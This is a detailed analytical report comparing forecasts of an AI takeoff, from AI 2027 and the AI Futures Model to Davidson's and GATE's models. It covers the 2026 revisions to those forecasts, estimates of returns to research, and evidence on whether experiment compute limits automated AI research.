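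In January 2026 he put the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model did, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He put TED-AI, the project's term for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a year and a half earlier than the model did. His two median dates were still about three years apart, but on AXRP he gave a median of 1.25 years for the time between the milestones. The two figures differ because both forecasts have long tails, as in AI 2027.

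Kokotajlo used his own parameters, then moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. His median time from automated coder to superintelligence was about a year and a half. He still expected roughly the events of AI 2027, perhaps taking a year or two longer. He thought it plausible that current AI learns too inefficiently from data, and too little from experience after training, to match people. But he thought AI might automate most research before either problem was solved, and that the faster research would soon solve both.

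He also wanted to examine whether steps that must happen in sequence could slow takeoff more than the model allows, since it treats experiment compute as the main bottleneck.

### Why it is slower than the 2025 model

The AI Futures Project attributes the slower takeoff mainly to its new way of estimating b. AI 2027 already included an estimate of the gap between median and top researchers, and the project considers its new β fairly favourable to fast progress, so the main reason for the change is the estimated speed at which AI improves at research taste. A b of 0.7 with the same β would require an M of about 0.65, more than two and a half times Lifland's median. AI 2027 therefore implied much faster gains in taste than the project now infers from AI's record in other fields.

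The arrival of the superhuman coder also moved back. With Lifland's median parameters, it went from January 2027 in one version of the old timelines model to December 2031 in the new one. The authors break down the five-year delay approximately as follows:

- Two years come from a smaller benefit from AI help before coding is fully automated. The old model did not properly account for diminishing returns, and it also overestimated how useful AI would be on the way to a superhuman coder, partly because of a bug.
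- One year comes from new parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend.
- One year comes from slower projected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff.
- One year comes from treating experiment compute as a separate input to research.

Most of this delay comes from changes to the model rather than new evidence about AI. The forecasters' own views moved less, because they had never relied entirely on the old model. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one.

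### The revisions of April and August 2026

Much of the delay disappeared within months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, down from 5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, measured at an 80% success rate. The changes to takeoff were minor, and only Kokotajlo's forecast became slightly faster.

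In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) relied less on time horizons than before, because nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding. They added two ways to estimate the effective compute that an automated coder needs. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

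A simplified version of the uplift method needs three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and 5 months for uplift minus 1 to double. (He subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI is no help.) Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. That takes 21 months and puts the automated coder in about May 2028.

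All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. But the methods are not fully independent, because the same people guessed the threshold for each one, and Lifland had seen the results of the simplified uplift calculation before he chose his uplift parameters.

The August update also made two changes to how the model handles takeoff, with opposite effects. One is to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly, which adds the retraining delay that Davidson analysed and makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

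The other change raised the estimates for research taste because of an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. The table shows the new parameters and a rough calculation of the b they imply. The calculation assumes that Lifland's December values for M and β corresponded to his parameters just before August, and applies the same β to everyone.

| Forecaster | Speed of AI's improvement in taste | Top researcher's taste relative to the median | Implied b |
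|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

By this calculation, taste alone produces acceleration with Halstead's and Kokotajlo's parameters but not with Lifland's. The three forecasters nearly agree about how much human researchers differ, so most of their disagreement is about how quickly AI improves.

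Halstead made further adjustments outside the model. To allow for AI's help with producing hardware, he capped the time from automated coder to TED-AI at two, five or ten years in three quarters of his simulations, split equally among the three caps. He also included a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for this period, because the AI Futures Project had only recently added retraining to the model and he thought there could be similar obstacles that nobody had considered.

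Since August, all the authors' forecasts have described what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, without deliberate slowdowns such as government intervention. They are therefore not directly comparable to forecasts like FutureSearch's, which include the possibility that governments will intervene. The authors' earlier documentation implied that they allowed for slowdowns, but in practice they had not thought much about the question, and some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none.

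### The November update

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reported that all its authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

METR's new study of Anthropic prompted the change. According to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined benchmark score (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. On these figures, AI help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues put this five months ahead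 of the AI 2027 scenario.

The size of the speed-up is less certain than the main estimate suggests. The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. The public report also omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. METR's result measures how much AI already helps human researchers, so it is stronger evidence for an early start to takeoff than for a low b once AI does all the research.

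## Why the predicted speeds differ

The five models' median durations range from about one year to more than three, but the models cover different parts of takeoff. The table uses each model's default or median settings.

| | AI 2027 | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | Davidson and Houlden | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Superhuman coder | AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do 10% of all tasks | AI can do all of a company's research | Automated coder |
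| End | Artificial superintelligence | 100% of cognitive tasks | 100% of all tasks | No milestone | Artificial superintelligence |
| What drives progress | AI research labour | Investment, and AI labour in research and the economy | Investment out of world output | AI research labour | Automated coding, research taste and new chips |
| Does compute grow? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Return to software research (r) | 2.8, then 1.56 | 1.25 | 0.44 or 1.25 | 1.2, falling to 0 | 0.79 from taste alone |
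| Ceiling on software efficiency | None in the calculation | 10^12 | 10^4 | 10^6 to 10^16 above the start | A limit on research ability |
| Median duration | 13 months | 2.9 years | None published | Over 3 years of normal progress in the first year | Over 3 years with Lifland's settings; his own forecast is about 2 |

The AI Futures Model's r of 0.79 comes from Lifland's December 2025 parameters. The August 2026 parameters imply an r of about 0.9 for Lifland and 1.2 for Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings lead to full automation in 2034, nine years after the simulation begins.

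### Different stretches of the same process

The Full Takeoff Model ends when AI can do all cognitive work, while most of AI 2027's takeoff happens after AI can do all AI research. A fairer comparison would start both when the superhuman coder arrives, which makes research five times as fast in AI 2027.

Davidson's simplified automation formula gives a rough estimate of when AI makes research five times as fast in his model. This happens when AI has automated 80% of research tasks if it only keeps pace with people on each task, or 42% if AI labour is unlimited. If the automated share rises evenly as effective compute grows, going from that point to full automation takes between 6% and 29% of the time needed to go from 20% to 100% automation. Davidson's simulated median for that longer period is 4.3 years for AI research, so the final part would take three to fifteen months.

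Davidson also expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation. Together, these figures put superintelligence at most 15 to 27 months after something like a superhuman coder, compared with 13 months in AI 2027. This rough calculation suggests that much of the difference between 2.9 years and one year comes from the choice of start and end points.

The pace of software progress in Davidson's simulation supports the same conclusion. In the median case, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years a decade before full automation, every 2.4 years five years before, and every 1.2 years two years before. One year before, it doubles every 0.2 years, about 14 times as fast as a decade before full automation. Part of this acceleration comes from higher spending on human researchers, but 14 is still between AI 2027's multipliers for the superhuman coder (5) and the superhuman AI researcher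 (25).

GATE covers a longer stretch than either model, partly because its end point includes physical work. Davidson and Houlden's results do not directly give a time to superintelligence.

### AI 2027 and the Full Takeoff Model after automation

AI 2027 still predicts faster progress than Davidson's work does once AI does all the research. The difference comes from higher returns to research, direct estimates of how much better AI will get, and a faster start. Compute cannot explain it, because AI 2027 keeps the stock of chips fixed while the Full Takeoff Model lets it grow.

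Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate r at 4. They compare this with Davidson's estimates, which were 2 in 2022 (his best guess for the point of full automation) and 1.2 by 2025. But their estimate of 4 applies to the period leading up to a superhuman AI researcher, and they use lower values after that milestone, so comparing 4 with 1.2 exaggerates the disagreement.

Kokotajlo and Lifland trace most of their disagreement with Davidson to how software improvements are measured. Davidson mainly measures "down", asking how much less compute newer algorithms need to match the performance of older AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to measure "up", asking how much more compute 2015 algorithms would need to match 2025 AI. The second figure could be far larger, because old methods may scale badly to new abilities or never reach them. They compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions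 of years and still lose to the best programs.

Davidson doubles r to allow for such gains, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think that is too little. Their argument supports a higher r but doesn't determine how much higher. If a gain is measured by how much more compute older methods would need to match newer AI, and the methods of 2015 could never match the AI of 2025, then both the gain and r would be infinite. Their figure of 4 comes instead from their five-year guess about human research.

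AI 2027 also estimates the value of better researchers directly. In Davidson's model, progress after automation comes mostly from running more AI labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to have better research taste too, meaning it will choose better experiments, and they think this alone could eventually make research at least a thousand times as fast as the best people could make it. They see no sign that taste levels off among top researchers, and they reason that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, one would probably have a researcher whose taste was about ten times as good as anyone's today. Their superintelligent AI researcher is roughly that good, and they think AI designs could go beyond anything possible in a human brain. They call this reasoning highly speculative, but the forecast depends on it, because the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 entirely through better taste.

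The starting speeds differ less than the values of r. In AI 2027, research runs at 25 times the human pace when AI takes over all of it. Davidson's expectations in 2023 imply a speed-up of at least 12 times, and he and Houlden later used a median of 8.

### AI 2027 and GATE

In GATE, better software speeds up AI research only indirectly, by raising world output, which increases the planner's research budget. This effect is very weak. To speed up research fivefold, as the superhuman coder does in AI 2027, the planner would have to multiply the budget by about 100,000. Even without the developers' downward adjustment to the effect of spending, it would have to grow 56-fold.

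The equation also omits the price of research labour. If AI could do a researcher's work for a hundredth of the salary, the same budget should pay for 100 times as much labour, but in GATE a dollar spent on research has the same effect whether people or AI systems do the work.

*GATE* explains that measuring research by total spending avoids having to track human and AI labour separately, and that spending becomes a more suitable measure as research relies less on people. Users can also change how strongly research responds to spending. Measuring research this way is reasonable in a model of how much society should invest. But making research respond more strongly to spending does not make AI researchers cheaper, so it does not restore the feedback in AI 2027.

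Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer Davidson's approach, in which better software contributes directly to further research. They connect GATE's approach to a view at Epoch AI that most of AI's value will come from automating the wider economy. They reply that automated research could quickly produce huge gains in ability even if most of the value eventually comes from elsewhere.

They also consider GATE's default ceiling on software efficiency, 10,000 times the 2025 level, far too low. In GATE, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left before the ceiling, so a hundredfold improvement halves the rate. With the Full Takeoff Model's ceiling of 10^12, the same improvement would reduce it by only a sixth.

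GATE includes economic limits that AI 2027 leaves out, such as the consumption that people must forgo now in order to invest and the cost of expanding chip production quickly. It also limits heat by capping usable computing power at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, which is what the most efficient possible chips of the current type could do with 1% of the solar energy that Earth receives.

These constraints matter most over a decade or more, when AI needs new factories, power and customers. AI 2027's median takeoff lasts about a year and takes place inside one company that already has its chips, so GATE gives little evidence against that forecast. Potlogea and Ho accept that their model effectively rules out a software intelligence explosion by design, so its failure to produce one is not a finding.

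### What r measures in each model

The values of r in the first table are not directly comparable, because each model measures a different output:

- AI 2027 counts doublings of the progress multiplier for each doubling of research-years.
- The Full Takeoff Model counts doublings of training efficiency for each doubling of cumulative spending.
- GATE also uses efficiency and spending, but with its own estimates of how research responds to money.
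- Davidson and Houlden convert all gains into an equivalent number of AI workers. The AI Futures Project considers this a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste.
- The AI Futures Model's 0.79 counts doublings of research speed, but only those that come from better taste.

Ord defines r differently, as 1 + λ − β, with λ and β as in the Jones equation. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, his r is 1 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 1.05, while theirs is 1.2. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 under both definitions, but a given value of r means something different under each.

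One conversion does work in theory. When AI does all the research in the Jones equation, research speed is proportional to S^λ, and cumulative effort, measured in research-years, is proportional to S^β. Each doubling of cumulative effort therefore brings λ/β doublings of research speed, so Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 can replace AI 2027's 2.8. The conversion still assumes that Davidson and Houlden correctly estimated how many extra workers a smarter AI is worth, and Kokotajlo and Lifland dispute that estimate.

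### Changing r in AI 2027

The calculation below uses AI 2027's formulas to illustrate how much this matters for the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. None of the modellers has published this calculation.

In the original forecast, the step takes 19 human-only years, or about 0.3 years with AI's help. With r = 1.2, it works as follows:

1. The multiplier still has to rise tenfold. Cumulative effort must therefore grow by a factor of 10^(1/1.2), or about 6.8.
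2. The field has 15 research-years behind it at the start. It needs about 102 in total, so people alone would take another 87 years.
3. Dividing that work by the rising multiplier gives (87/25) × (1 − 25/250) / ln(10), or about 1.4 years.
4. If both multipliers are half as large, 12.5 and 125, the step takes twice as long, about 2.7 years.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of r.

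| r | Human-only years | Years with multipliers of 25 to 250 | Years with multipliers of 12.5 to 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2.8 (AI 2027) | 19 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 87 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.79 | 262 | 4.1 | 8.2 |

Davidson's 2022 guess of 2 would add only about two and a half months to AI 2027's forecast for this step. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from his later reduction to 1.2, which partly reflects the effect of holding experiment compute fixed.

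The calculation may understate the effect, because it changes r only from the superhuman AI researcher onwards. AI 2027 assumes that the multiplier rises about fivefold between AI that matches the median researcher and a superhuman AI researcher. With r = 1.2, people would need 28 years to make that progress instead of 5. The field would then have accumulated 38 research-years, so the next tenfold rise would require 222 more. At the original multipliers, that rise would take three and a half years.

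On the other hand, the bottom row is probably too slow as a forecast, because a company would add many chips over four years.

### Which assumptions matter most

The length of takeoff before full automation depends mostly on how much training AI needs and how far apart partial and full automation are, the two most important settings in Davidson's analysis. AI 2027 avoids both questions by starting with a superhuman coder.

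After that point, the disputed assumptions can be ranked by how much they change AI 2027's total of about 0.86 years, the sum of its three gaps by the formula:

1. **Whether better AI speeds up research further.** If the multiplier stayed at 5, the 118 years of human research in the forecast would take about 24 years. This is the main difference from GATE.
2. **The return to research.** Lowering r to 1.2 in the last two gaps raises the total to about 2.6 years. At 0.79, it is more than ten years.
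3. **The multiplier when AI takes over all research.** Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey-based range for the superhuman AI researcher, 8 to 139, gives totals from 2.1 years down to less than four months.
4. **Growth in compute.** This matters mainly in slow takeoffs, which leave time to add many chips.
5. **The ceiling.** In the AI Futures Model, limits on ability usually have little effect before superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland say much the same about their scenario. If the multiplier stopped rising at 1,000 instead of 2,000, their formula would add about three days. A ceiling as low as GATE's could matter far more, because it might stop progress before AI reached superintelligence.

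## Historical data on diminishing returns

AI 2027's takeoff would be about three times as long if its implied returns to research (r) were replaced with Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2. Nobody has measured r for research done by AI, so modellers estimate it from research done by people. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r for several kinds of software, and Davidson and Houlden started from one of those estimates.

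### Five kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones equation to the history of a chess program, image recognition, reinforcement learning, linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) and SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once). For each, they needed measures of research effort and output. They usually measured output by how much less computing power the software needed for the same result, but for reinforcement learning they used how much less practice the AI needed.

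The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record the playing strength of new versions and test proposed changes on a shared online system. Erdil and colleagues converted about 250 measurements of strength into gains in efficiency and used the number of tests per day to measure effort. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Because 1 is only slightly more than one standard error above that estimate, even these data leave it unclear whether r is below 1.

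A simpler method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing. For Stockfish, these were 55% and 23% a year, which gives a very different r of 2.4. This shortcut assumes that both were growing steadily. But under the exponents that Erdil and colleagues estimated, efficiency was growing faster than the testing could sustain, and its growth rate should have been falling by about a sixth each year. Many rough estimates for AI use the same shortcut.

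For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only the average rate of improvement over the whole period. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. With so little data, they started from a wide range of possible values for r, about 0.03 to 37, and narrowed it to the values that fitted best.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval |
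|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, the level at which progress would accelerate if AI did the research. Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the data for SAT solvers are especially rough. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and another paper's statement that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

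They call their conclusions tentative because a single observation cannot show whether the equation fits a field. They calculated the intervals by assuming that it does and that they had counted the right researchers. In a new field, the number of specialists grows much faster than the number of people in the wider discipline, so counting only specialists gives a lower r. Counting researchers also leaves out other causes of progress, such as growth in the computing power available for experiments. Even in chess, people may have run more tests because the program was improving, rather than the program improving because they ran more tests.

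Erdil and colleagues applied their method to US productivity from 1948 to 2014 and estimated r at about 0.25. But research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that the 66 years of data held about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would. They could not rule out that research effort, as they measured it, had no effect on productivity.

### Adapting the figures to AI

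Eth and Davidson's starting range for r, 1 to 4, is close to the spread of the medians in the table. They halved it to allow for past growth in experiment compute. Suppose efficiency quadrupled while the number of researchers doubled. The shortcut gives an r of 2. But if more computing power caused one of the two doublings in efficiency, the return to the researchers' own work was only 1. How much to subtract is a matter of judgement, because researchers and computing power grew together.

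Davidson and Houlden began with the median for image recognition, 1.4, and several adjustments lowered it to 1.2. Applying the same adjustments to both ends of the 90% interval gives 0.7 to 2.1. They chose a wider range, 0.4 to 3.6, which is reasonable because the adjustments are uncertain too.

### Measuring down and measuring up

Their largest upward adjustment doubles r to allow for smarter AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this too small. Historical data mostly measure gains at old levels of performance ("down") rather than at today's level ("up"). For example, the training compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019.

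The two measures can differ greatly. For example, each extra point on a test might multiply the compute needed by 100 with an old method but by only 10 with a new one.

| Test score | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the best system scored 1 with the old method and scores 3 now, and cumulative research effort rose eightfold, or three doublings, over the same period. The gain is tenfold measured down and thousandfold measured up. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, so r is 1.1 measured down. A thousandfold gain is about 10 doublings, so r is 3.3 measured up, and both values correctly describe the same history.

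Takeoff depends on how much more research the better AI can do. Figures in Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough estimate. A doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that a doubling of training efficiency does the same. An older study of the trade-off between training a model and running it implies that each point is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. A doubling of training efficiency is therefore worth about two to four times as many copies, or one to two doublings of the AI workforce. Davidson's factor of 2 corresponds to two doublings, the top of that range.

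This is only weak evidence against Kokotajlo and Lifland's view. Cunningham and colleagues note that the estimate combines studies of different tasks and different generations of models. It is also based on tasks where a weaker model can catch up by using more compute, while Kokotajlo and Lifland are most concerned with tasks where it never could.

Researchers could test part of the dispute by training old methods at many scales and checking whether the gap keeps widening. A more direct test would give the same research problem to a few copies of a new model and to larger and larger teams of an older one. If 50 copies of the old model matched one copy of the new one, that would quantify the gain. If no team was large enough, counting extra copies would understate the gain for that kind of problem.

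### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new kinds of language model at several scales to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues first removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model. Most of the improvements had each made training less than twice as efficient, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, a design common before the Transformer replaced it, but it was actually 7.9 times as efficient. Even after adding estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

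Most of the rest seems to come from gains that grow with the size of the training run. At a modest level of performance, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a higher level it needed 29 times less, and extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives 77 times less. Later refinements to the Transformer saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested. The other scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data.

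Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a 3,360-fold total gain at the scale of 2023. The Transformer and the better rule account for 88% of that gain, measured in doublings.

The Transformer's gain over the LSTM is a real example of the gap between measuring down and measuring up. The gain is 3 doublings at the modest level of performance and 6.3 at 2017 scale. The ratio is close to Davidson's factor of 2, but it comes from a single design change and is based only on how well the models predict text.

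This finding also weakens the case for an explosion on fixed hardware. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew whenever companies scaled up training, even without new ideas. A regression that attributes all of this growth to researchers' work overestimates r. Once a company stops adding chips, its existing methods stop gaining from scale, and all further progress has to come from new ideas.

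Measured in doublings, a 100-fold gain is 54% smaller than a 22,000-fold gain, so by a rough calculation the same research effort would imply an r at least 54% lower. Davidson and Houlden already reduce r by 43% to account for the lack of larger computers. Reducing it by 54% instead would lower their final estimate from 1.2 to just under 1. But Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that the 22,000-fold estimate is about ten times too high. If so, r would be at least 40% lower, which is close to Davidson and Houlden's 43%.

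Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the gain from algorithms can never exceed the amount of training compute available. A company with 1,000 units of compute could then gain at most a factor of 1,000 from better algorithms, so its effective compute could not exceed a million units until it bought more chips.

They also suggest that historical data may give too pessimistic an estimate, because researchers expected to have more compute every year and so may have found methods that work best at large scale. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories do now. It is unclear how much they would find.

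The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest commercial models are thousands of times bigger, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. They also exclude progress in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

### How fast algorithms are improving

Estimates of the current rate of progress vary more than estimates of r do. The table shows the annual figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected and a late-2025 estimate from Epoch AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.5 months for the Epoch AI estimate. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

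The last column shows each growth rate divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort tripled every year, and they made this calculation only for the third row.

| Estimate | Annual gain in efficiency | Doubling time | Rough return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5× | 21 months | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.8 |
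| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3× | 8 months | 1.0 |
| All software improvements, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 7 months | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI, late 2025 | 6.3× | 4.5 months | 1.7 |
| All software improvements, 2026 estimate | 10× | 4 months | 2.1 |

Neither source gives ranges for these rates. The assumed growth of effort is also uncertain, because companies publish little about how they divide research spending between staff and computing power. Effort includes the compute used for experiments, so the return to labour alone is lower. If labour accounted for half of the effort, every figure in the last column would halve, and only the bottom one would remain above 1. Davidson's doubling to account for smarter AI would cancel that reduction.

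Epoch AI also published estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill in 2025. Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1. Like those in the 2024 study, these estimates use the number of paper authors as a measure of effort.

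Chan and colleagues use the averages to illustrate what full automation could do. In their example, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it does now, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

That result depends on λ, the exponent on research labour, as well as on r. The average λ is 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Most models use a λ of at most 1. With r unchanged, lowering λ to 1 extends the time to about two years. Lowering it to 0.3, the exponent on labour in Davidson and Houlden's median case, extends it to six years.

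Historical data is little help in choosing between these values. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, researchers can estimate the ratio of the two exponents, r, but not each exponent separately. For image recognition, Erdil and colleagues give a 90% interval for λ of 0.3 to 6.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

The regressions suggest that diminishing returns are milder in software than in the American economy overall, where r is about 0.25. They also give some support to values of r within a factor of two or three of 1, but that range is too wide to distinguish between the takeoff models. The r of 2.8 implied by AI 2027 is above the 90% interval for image recognition but inside the intervals for reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. This comparison is rough, because AI 2027 measures output by the speed of research.

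Applying these results to AI requires assumptions that historical data cannot test. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends directly on how much compute each one needs. Researchers do not know whether returns are similar for training efficiency and runtime efficiency.

The research workforce would also grow much faster than it has in the historical data. Economists have mostly tested the Jones equation on growth of a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues expect that, at the current rate of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce could grow a hundredfold in months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. Because some problems have to be solved in sequence, a workforce that grows this quickly might achieve less than the equation predicts.

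AI might also achieve more than the equation predicts. Most estimates of r leave out gains from later training and better tools. Counting authors also treats every researcher as equal, although one genius may achieve what no number of mediocre researchers could. If AI became much better than the best people, its effect on research could be larger than any count of extra workers would suggest.

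## Evidence on experiment compute as a bottleneck

Full automation could multiply a company's research workforce a hundredfold while its stock of chips stayed the same, so the workforce might have far more ideas than it could test. How much faster research would go depends on how well labour can replace experiments, and the takeoff models differ on this. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute, whereas in the AI Futures Model even unlimited coding labour makes research only about 15 times as fast.

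### A hundredfold rise in labour

Economists usually combine two inputs with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), stays constant:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research output, K is experiment compute, L is labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. The table gives the formula's results when compute and labour have equal weights and output starts at 1.

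| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 30 | None |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is below 1, the two are complements, and adding labour alone can't raise the company's output past a ceiling. If σ is 1 or higher, there is no ceiling, and above 1 the two are substitutes, so labour can increasingly replace compute. This describes the immediate effect of adding labour, before ideas get harder to find.

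Most measurements of σ come from other industries. According to Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. They argued that a value this low would stop a software intelligence explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

Davidson doubts that studies of factories are a good guide to AI research. The ratio of labour to capital in these studies often varies only about twofold, while a takeoff could change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, companies reorganise production to suit the inputs they have, which brings σ closer to 1. AIs that think very fast might reorganise their research in days.

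Davidson thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and argues that the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But under the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour already multiplies output by 10 at the bottom of the range and by 32 at the top. Overall, he estimated a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

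### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research itself. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the amount of research it wants to do. The mix then follows this equation:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

Here w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company raises its compute per employee about threefold when σ is 0.5, tenfold when σ is 1 and a hundredfold when σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate σ from how companies responded to changing prices.

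Whitfill and Wu use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a data company, and include non-research staff. Wages come from financial statements where available, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental cost of the chips that each company probably used. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year.

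The estimate has two versions. The baseline version assumes that research needs computing power, whatever the size of the experiments. The "frontier experiments" version assumes that research needs experiments close in size to the company's largest training run. If chips become ten times cheaper while the largest run grows a hundredfold, an experiment of fixed size costs a tenth as much as before, but one at 1% of the size of the largest run costs ten times as much.

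| Data used | σ, baseline | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

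Companies have spent a growing share of their research money on compute, which has opposite implications in the two versions. The baseline version uses the price of computing power, which fell a lot relative to wages, so the growing share means that companies were replacing labour with compute. The other version uses the price of frontier experiments, which rose relative to wages, so the growing share means that companies paid the higher price because staff could not replace the experiments.

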